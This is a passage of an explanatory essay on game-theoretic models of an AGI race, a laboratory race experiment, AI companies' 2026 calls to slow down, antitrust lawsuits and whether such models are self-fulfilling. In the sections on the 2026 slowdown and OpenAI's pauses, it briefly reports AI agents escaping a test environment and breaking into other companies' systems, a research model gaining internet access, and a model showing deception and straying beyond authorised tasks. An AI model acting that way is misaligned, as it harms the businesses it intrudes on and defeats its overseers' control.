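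Abraham and her co-authors, who work at the RAND Corporation, call their model "mathematically neutral". The formula favours neither racing nor restraint, but the model builds in some important assumptions: AGI is certain to arrive, both countries assess the risks in the same way, and once one country has accelerated, the other adds no further danger by accelerating too. This last assumption guarantees that accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival, however large *c* is. If the second country's acceleration did add danger, and that danger reduced the country's payoff by more than 2, it would do better to stay on the baseline plan. Abraham and her colleagues list the assumption of no further danger among the model's limitations.

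They also studied a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration, and each country can detect what the other is doing. In Root's model of American and Chinese sabotage, however, repetition made the competition worse.

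In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues added a gap in capability between the two states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The model has four possible "strategic worlds":

- Preemption, in which both states race.
- Trust, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
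- Safe Harmony, in which both pause.
- Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give Preemption if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony if it is worse than that.

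Subversion requires a gap in capability. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states used the same strategy. The frontrunner will pause, whatever the laggard does, if a catastrophe is at least about as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing against a paused frontrunner, so it will race unless a catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.

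In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that choose a "moratorium" still compete to finish, but they move slowly and take no risk. A frontrunner that chooses this option therefore keeps most of its chance of winning. It might be much less willing to accept a real ban, which would take that chance away.

The 15 percent figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues based it partly on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. But the share of researchers who are worried is not the probability of a catastrophe. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk from racing, the point at which two equal states could sustain a mutual pause rises from about 1.6 to about 2.9 times the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a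 moratorium at present, but they argue that concern about losing control has been growing since 2023, citing polls, expert statements and new safety institutes.

### How the number of firms affects safety

Economists usually expect competition between companies to benefit the public. A race to AGI may be an exception, because a careful company can lose to a careless one before anyone finds out which product was safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors.

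*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects racing to leave it worse off.

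A much simpler example has both features. Suppose all firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance of disaster equals the share of the winner's budget spent on speed. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 1 if there is one. If each firm chooses its best reply to the others, the results are as follows.

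| Number of firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With four firms, each would be better off if none of them raced. But a firm that quit while the other three kept racing would still face the danger they create, with no chance of winning. It would expect to lose about 0.25 or more, so it stays. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), saying that if a catastrophe will affect firms whether or not they are in the market, "they may as well participate".

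This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. In the model, a rule that slows everyone can leave every firm better off. A firm can also gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach, because its competitors respond by slowing down. That result conflicts with the common argument that one company's restraint lets its rivals win the race.

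Whether limiting firms' resources, such as computing power, makes AGI safer depends on how many firms are competing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers also found that a public project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful.

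These results depend on the size of the prize for being first. If several firms could share the market, as they do in most industries, a firm would have much less reason to sacrifice safety for a small gain in speed.

### Whether greater danger leads to restraint

Two recent models reach opposite conclusions about what happens as an AI disaster becomes more costly or more likely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who are close to finishing AGI. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses 500. Deployment costs 10 either way. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. The other player faces the same risk of disaster but gains nothing, so its expected payoff is −100. Each therefore prefers to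 deploy first, even at an expected loss. If each player would lose 5,000 in a disaster instead, the payoffs are −930 and −1,000. Deploying first is still better by 70, because the expected loss from disaster is the same for both players and cancels out.

Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the harm from a disaster increases, because players expect a loss under more conditions while the advantage of going first stays the same. Distrust increases that advantage. If a player thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the advantage rises from 70 to 120 when the harm from a disaster is 500, and to 570 when it is 5,000. The players who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to race.

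Tan proposes holding developers liable for unsafe deployment or making the winner share the prize. In the example, if the prize were split equally, the first player to deploy would get −70 and the other would get −60, so neither would want to go first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, so any restraint in the model comes from self-interest.

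Suppose that developing AI at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety research does. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both pace themselves. Both firms are therefore better off racing if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year, and a long-term agreement to pace would break down.

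Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing still loses its lead and gets only a temporary reduction in risk. Above 10 percent, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

When tied firms' AI is moderately ahead of safety research, they stop, let the research catch up, and then pace themselves. If their AI is too far ahead, they race, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and too long a period of danger. Firms that would have agreed to slow down early may therefore refuse later, even though the danger is greater.

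Tan's players ignore the size of the danger because their choice can't change it. If one holds back, the other deploys an equally risky system. In the earlier payoff table, the danger also cancels out when B builds, because *qD* appears in both cells of that column. It doesn't appear when both players pause, which is why danger can support restraint there. Tan accepts this difference, explaining that his model describes a race already under way, while Abraham and her co-authors describe the choice before it starts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival may then stop after catching up.

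The models also differ on whether secrecy helps. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once, and a team that knows more about its rivals can better judge how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when its rival breaks an agreement, but the longer the rival hides its progress, the larger the lead it can build before the response. At moderate levels of risk, restraint holds only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

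| Model | What one side changes by holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | It avoids the shared cost, but only if the other side holds back too | Prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is low, coordination game if it is high |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | It is less likely to win, but any win is safe | Four possible worlds, depending mainly on the cost of catastrophe |
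| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It makes its own AI safer, and rivals may slow down too | More firms mean more risk, and many firms race at an expected loss |
| Tan | It changes only who deploys first | A worse disaster does not deter anyone |
| Fudenberg and Koh | It can reduce the risk to both, and its rival may respond | Racing at low risk, either at moderate risk, pacing at high risk |

### Whether the winner takes everything

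Most arguments for racing assume that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Advocates of racing reason that AGI would automate most work, including research. The country that controlled it would grow richer and invent new technology much faster than its rivals, and would turn that lead into military superiority. Some advocates add that AI could speed up AI research itself, so a lead of a few months might become permanent.

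In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would allow complete domination. They argue that without a decisive advantage, a race to AGI would have no clear finishing line, just as countries don't race to a particular level of national income. Losing would also be less frightening, because the other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

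Their argument implies a lower threshold of risk above which a mutual pause becomes stable. If *D* is 9 and *W* falls from 1 to 0.25, the threshold drops from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The loss from pausing while a rival builds also falls in proportion to *W*, so each side needs less confidence that the other will pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is dangerous even if the winner does gain a decisive advantage. A country that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before its rival finishes, and anyone who gained control of the winning system could misuse it. A larger prize can therefore mean a larger risk, whereas the simple model treats *W*, *D* and *q* as independent. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's conduct affects what its opponent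 does.

This argument is limited on its own because governments act on what they believe the prize to be. A government that wrongly believes the prize is world domination has the same incentive to race as one that believes it correctly.

### What "we must race" depends on

Critics of race models are right that having rivals isn't enough to show that we must race, because the conclusion also depends on estimates of the payoffs. Someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good is in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the probability of losing control at 5 percent. If they put it at 20 percent, they are in a stag hunt, and the same equations support a mutual pause. Anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma without giving those numbers is assuming the conclusion that we must race.

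But this is a criticism of how people use the models, and the models made it possible. They also show which estimates a disagreement depends on. In 2024, for example, the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him on the incentive to race ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". The incentive to break an agreement that the other side is keeping exists only below the threshold, so whether it exists depends on *q*, *W* and *D*. Fear of the other side can also cause a race above the threshold, where that fear depends on how well each side can check what the other is doing. Inspections could reduce the fear, but below the threshold they would help only if they came with penalties for breaking the agreement.

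The same post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If they also think such a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, and the model's other assumptions hold, then by their own estimates they are in a stag hunt. Each might reply that the risk is lower if his own company wins. They would then disagree about whose AI is safer, and the simple model would need a separate *q* for each company.

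## Whether people and AI companies behave as race models predict

Race models predict what developers would do if each weighed the risks and chose the best response to the others. A laboratory version of an AI race provides some evidence on whether people behave this way, as does the conduct of the AI companies in 2026, when their leaders said publicly that development should slow down.

### An AI race in the laboratory

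In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each player also earned points in every round, as follows.

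| Points for one round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the pair, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60 percent and the winner had played Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance was 30 percent.

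In a single round, Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more than Safe. Over a whole race, the better choice depends on the maximum risk. The next table uses the payoff formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han give for players who choose the same option in every round. Its last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
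|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56% |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 percent, the choice between the two plans is a stag hunt, and playing Safe is worthwhile only if a player is at least 68 percent sure the rival will too. At 90 percent, it is still a stag hunt, but a player needs to be only 3 percent sure.

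Players can also change course during a race. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two plans that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four plans available, both players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout at 10 and 60 percent, and Safe throughout at 90 percent.

Participants behaved almost identically at 60 and 90 percent risk, although on either analysis players who calculated the risk would have been far more careful at 90. Two of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions failed. Before collecting data, they had registered a prediction that the higher risk would make people play more safely. They had also predicted that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often that person played Unsafe.

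The result at 10 percent is harder to interpret. Participants played Unsafe more often in that condition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics and how each race had gone. Fernández Domingos and Han added the condition only after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent condition.

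### What the players responded to

After the planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

Players' choices were most clearly linked to their rival's last move. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time, that is an increase to about 70 percent. However, in a regression that allowed some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between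 pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to play it again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, but this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

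The experiment gives some evidence that people in a race respond to each other. That favours models in which players choose repeatedly and can react, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models with a single choice. The experiment gives no evidence that people calculate the risk and adjust to it, whereas the stag hunt argument relies on developers changing their behaviour once the danger passes a certain threshold.

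It is hard to know how far these results apply to AI companies. The participants were anonymous, could not talk to each other and played for a £2 prize. Company leaders know their rivals, make public statements and employ people to assess risks. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but they did not test it, because every participant had one rival and the same prize to win. They also did not control what each rival did, so they can't show that one player's move caused the other's. Replacing the rival with a computer that followed a fixed schedule would test this better.

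### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a way to let leading developers and governments slow or pause AI development together. It did not offer to pause alone. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead. It said a credible slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Anthropic warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever kept going could take the lead.

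That describes a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone can't solve it, so Anthropic's proposal makes most sense as a repeated game, in which the others would start racing again if they caught someone cheating.

Anthropic's record also fits the pessimistic models. Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that the company had walked back a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic said it was responding to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. Like any decision to race, this one is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

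On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026). By August 2, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026).

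The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They risked little by signing, so their signatures don't show what their employers would do. In a stag hunt, though, even such a statement can be useful, because it gives each company some reason to think that the others would also prefer a joint slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies would still race even if they fully believed the statement.

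The largest step came on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
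2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps depended on other people. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

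Dario Amodei's rivals answered his essay the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

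Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because the Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more. This is close to the result of the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader facing a bitter rival can take extra safety precautions only until they use up its lead.

### Assurance or self-interest

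The companies' quick replies on September 12 seemed to give each other the assurance that a stag hunt requires. But companies can also have selfish reasons to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. A rule that slows everyone equally can protect whoever is ahead. Berkowitz suggested that companies may also accept limits now to avoid a harsher crackdown later.

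On this account, Musk and Altman were behind, so protecting the leader's position can't explain why they agreed. They might have hoped Anthropic would slow down more than they did. They might also have wanted to look responsible.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. Their refusal would be weak evidence of this, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would refuse to slow down first whether or not it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down. A more informative test would be whether a company supports rules that would take away its own lead.

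### What the companies did next

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

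The companies made the most progress on outside evaluation. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This fits the laboratory race, where players tended to copy their rival's last move, although here the move was a safe one. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, however, because the White House accord had encouraged similar steps.

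There was no comparable progress on speed. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as a mixture of collective action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals soon. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. In December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed on measuring AI progress but not on the limit.

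The companies also kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reviewed both models that month. Musk, who had agreed with Amodei in September, predicted on November 10 that his company's next major model would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK.

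The companies never agreed on a speed, so it would be too strong to say that they broke an agreement to slow down. They may well have moved more slowly than they otherwise would have, though the government might be partly responsible. Nolan reported that, before the July statement, officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. By August 19, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier looked "sort of paused" without any formal agreement, and pointed to a White House plan to vet new models.

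The companies let evaluators in but put off giving up a lead, which is a much bigger sacrifice. Both a single-round prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are consistent with this. Their predictions would differ once the evaluators let each company see that its rivals were slowing down, because each company would then want to slow down too in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Competing for a reputation

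Amodei (2026) is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition itself can make companies safer. He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that a few such conversations almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says that customers and the media sometimes have the same influence.

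In the payoff table, a good reputation raises the payoff for being careful. If skilled researchers prefer careful employers, a company may gain more from a safety measure than it loses in speed. It would then adopt the measure whatever its rivals did, and there would be no dilemma. The spread of embedded evaluators is a plausible example.

The mechanism works best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice. Nobody has shown that it would persuade a company to give up six months of progress. Most of the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves the others. He accepts that being in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

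He doesn't think reputation is enough. In the same essay, he proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and describes voluntary first steps by Anthropic. He also rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

### OpenAI's pauses

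OpenAI slowed down on its own several times in 2026, which is hard to explain as a strict prisoner's dilemma. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*).

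OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

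A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have kept training and released the model. There are a few possible reasons why OpenAI didn't.

One explanation is that the company itself bore much of the risk. A company whose AI agents break into other businesses can expect lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators, even if none of its rivals has an accident. A developer that bears enough of the danger from its own systems does best to stop and fix them, whatever other developers do.

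An unsafe model may also be a bad product. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers don't want to buy an assistant like that, so cancelling the release may have been ordinary quality control, which markets usually encourage.

The pauses were also short. A company that stops for eleven days loses some of its lead, but probably not the race. The pauses may also have helped OpenAI's reputation while members of Congress were discussing much stricter controls. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. If that was the real reason, the decision was more expensive than the pauses.

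These explanations all work even if OpenAI is selfish, but they depend on payoffs that the usual table leaves out. The pauses are good evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never slow down alone. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stay slow for a year, with no accident to recover from, while its rivals moved ahead.

### Two lawsuits

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all other paying subscribers in the country. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money.

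The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down. They accept that a company may decide by itself to slow down, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. They cite the replies to Amodei's essay as evidence of an agreement, and say it began with the July statement.

The law has good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. A price-fixing cartel is also a prisoner's dilemma. If two airlines both charge high fares, they earn more than if both charge low fares, but each can gain by undercutting the other. We want the airlines to defect, because passengers pay for their cooperation through higher fares. Two AI companies that agree to slow down may have exactly the same payoff table as the airlines, but their agreement affects other people differently.

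Suppose a year's slowdown deprives each of 100 million subscribers of improvements worth $50, but reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The subscribers lose $5 billion, while the public gains an expected $10 billion. A court that considers only the market for subscriptions will leave out that gain. The lower risk is an externality, and many who benefit from it have never paid for a subscription.

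The distinction between individual and collective restraint is also a problem in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, it lets each company slow down alone, which none has a reason to do, but forbids the agreement that would make them all better off. In a stag hunt, companies might slow down without a formal agreement if they were confident enough in each other. Public promises can build that confidence, but the plaintiffs treat them as evidence of an illegal deal.

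The plaintiffs have a stronger argument than the one about the value of their subscriptions. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Companies free to set a common speed could choose one that suits them and keeps out competitors. On this view, elected governments should set the limits.

That route is open in principle. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Altman replied to Amodei that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in their safety work. Much of that, including outside evaluation,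 needs no agreement on speed.

On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in San Francisco with the opposite aim of blocking further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

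The September plaintiffs use company leaders' public statements about the danger as evidence that the companies agreed to slow down, while the November plaintiffs use them to argue that the companies should stop.

If the November plaintiffs won, a court order could restrain all five companies at once, which they can't easily do themselves because they would have to trust their rivals or make a deal with them. The order would not bind developers in China, so by Amodei's reasoning the five could safely stop only for as long as their lead over Chinese developers lasted.

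## Whether the models create the competition they describe

Company leaders in 2026 said that competitive pressure kept them from slowing down on their own. Some critics think economic models add to that pressure, because people who are told that their rivals will race have a reason to race too. A model is self-fulfilling if its spread makes people behave as it describes.

Suppose a newspaper predicts that a sound bank will fail. If frightened depositors withdraw their money and the bank runs out of cash, the story has caused the failure it predicted. The sociologist Robert K. Merton analysed bank runs in this way in 1948. If depositors ignore the story and the bank survives, the prediction was simply false. It was also false if the bank survives after buying more advertising in response, although the story did influence what the bank did. A prediction can also defeat itself, for example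 if the story leads the government to guarantee deposits.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) similarly distinguishes economic theories that people simply use, theories whose use has some effect, and self-fulfilling theories, whose use makes the economy more like the theory. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe the reverse, in which using a model undermines its own assumptions.

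### How traders helped a formula come true

MacKenzie's main example is the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, reached the same result by a different method. The formula calculates what a call option should cost. A call option on a share is the right to buy it at a fixed price by a fixed date.

At first the Black-Scholes formula described option prices poorly. MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and its Worlds* that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit in New York's small options market. Scholes's student Dan Galai found even larger gaps between the formula and market prices on the exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the gaps in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

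Black sold traders sheets of theoretical option prices. The traders used them to find options that were expensive compared with others on the same share. They sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which pushed market prices towards the prices the formula gave.

The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed traders could borrow freely to buy shares, but American rules prevented this. The rules later allowed professional options traders to borrow the full cost of shares they held to offset their risks, as long as they held roughly the number the theory implied.

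The formula's fit to market prices got worse again after the stock market crash of October 19, 1987. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, a fall that large had a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. MacKenzie uses the worse fit to answer sceptics who might say that the formula was right all along and traders gradually learned it. Traders who had discovered the correct prices would have had no reason to abandon them. This isn't conclusive, since the correct prices may themselves have changed after the crash, but it makes the sceptics' explanation harder to defend.

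MacKenzie limits what he claims from this case. He chose it partly because it looked promising, and he accepts that new technology also made the formula's assumptions more realistic by lowering trading costs. He denies that financial economics has turned people in general into rational egoists.

Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, explains why the standard of proof matters. Markets consist of what people do, so ideas about markets trivially play some part in them. A much stronger claim, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, is that people with enough authority could have made any formula come true. To establish a claim that is neither trivial nor implausible, a researcher needs a record of how people behaved before the model spread, an account of how it changed their behaviour, and reasons to reject other explanations.

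### The argument applied to AI

The argument that race models are self-fulfilling has three steps:

1. The leaders of a company or state learn that their rivals will race whatever happens.
2. This belief makes racing their own best reply.
3. Their rivals see them racing and race too, which appears to confirm what the leaders learned.

This reasoning is sound in a stag hunt. In the earlier table, each laboratory gets 2 if both slow down, 1 if it races and 0 if it slows down alone, so laboratory A should slow down if it is more than 50 percent sure that B will. If A is 70 percent sure, slowing down is worth 1.4 on average and racing is worth 1, so A plans to slow down.

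An adviser now tells A that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and A's confidence that B will slow down falls to 40 percent. The expected payoff from slowing down drops to 0.8, so A races. B had also planned to slow down, but races when it sees A racing. Each laboratory gets 1 instead of 2. The adviser can point to the race as proof that the advice was right, although both laboratories would have slowed down if A had not received it.

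The second step fails in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Racing is A's dominant strategy, so A races whether it is 40 percent, 70 percent or completely sure that B will cooperate, and the adviser does not change A's choice. Beliefs matter again if the game is repeated, because a player who expects cooperation in return may gain by cooperating.

The charge is therefore strongest when people mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae thinks standard game theory teaching encourages this mistake. In *Prisoners of Reason*, she models the Cold War arms race as both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each superpower would most like to be the only one with weapons, while in the stag hunt, each would most like both to disarm. Her "bright-line test" for telling them apart is whether a player would still defect if certain that the other would cooperate. She argues that standard teaching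 doesn't emphasise this test, so students may not realise that a player who defects out of fear would prefer to cooperate.

A laboratory that makes the opposite mistake, taking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, may slow down while its rival races and get the worst possible payoff. Warning a laboratory that its rivals will race is bad advice only if they would not have raced otherwise.

A model could also change what people want. If learning game theory made people care less about others, it could turn a stag hunt into a real prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have looked for this effect in economics students.

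### Whether studying economics makes people less cooperative

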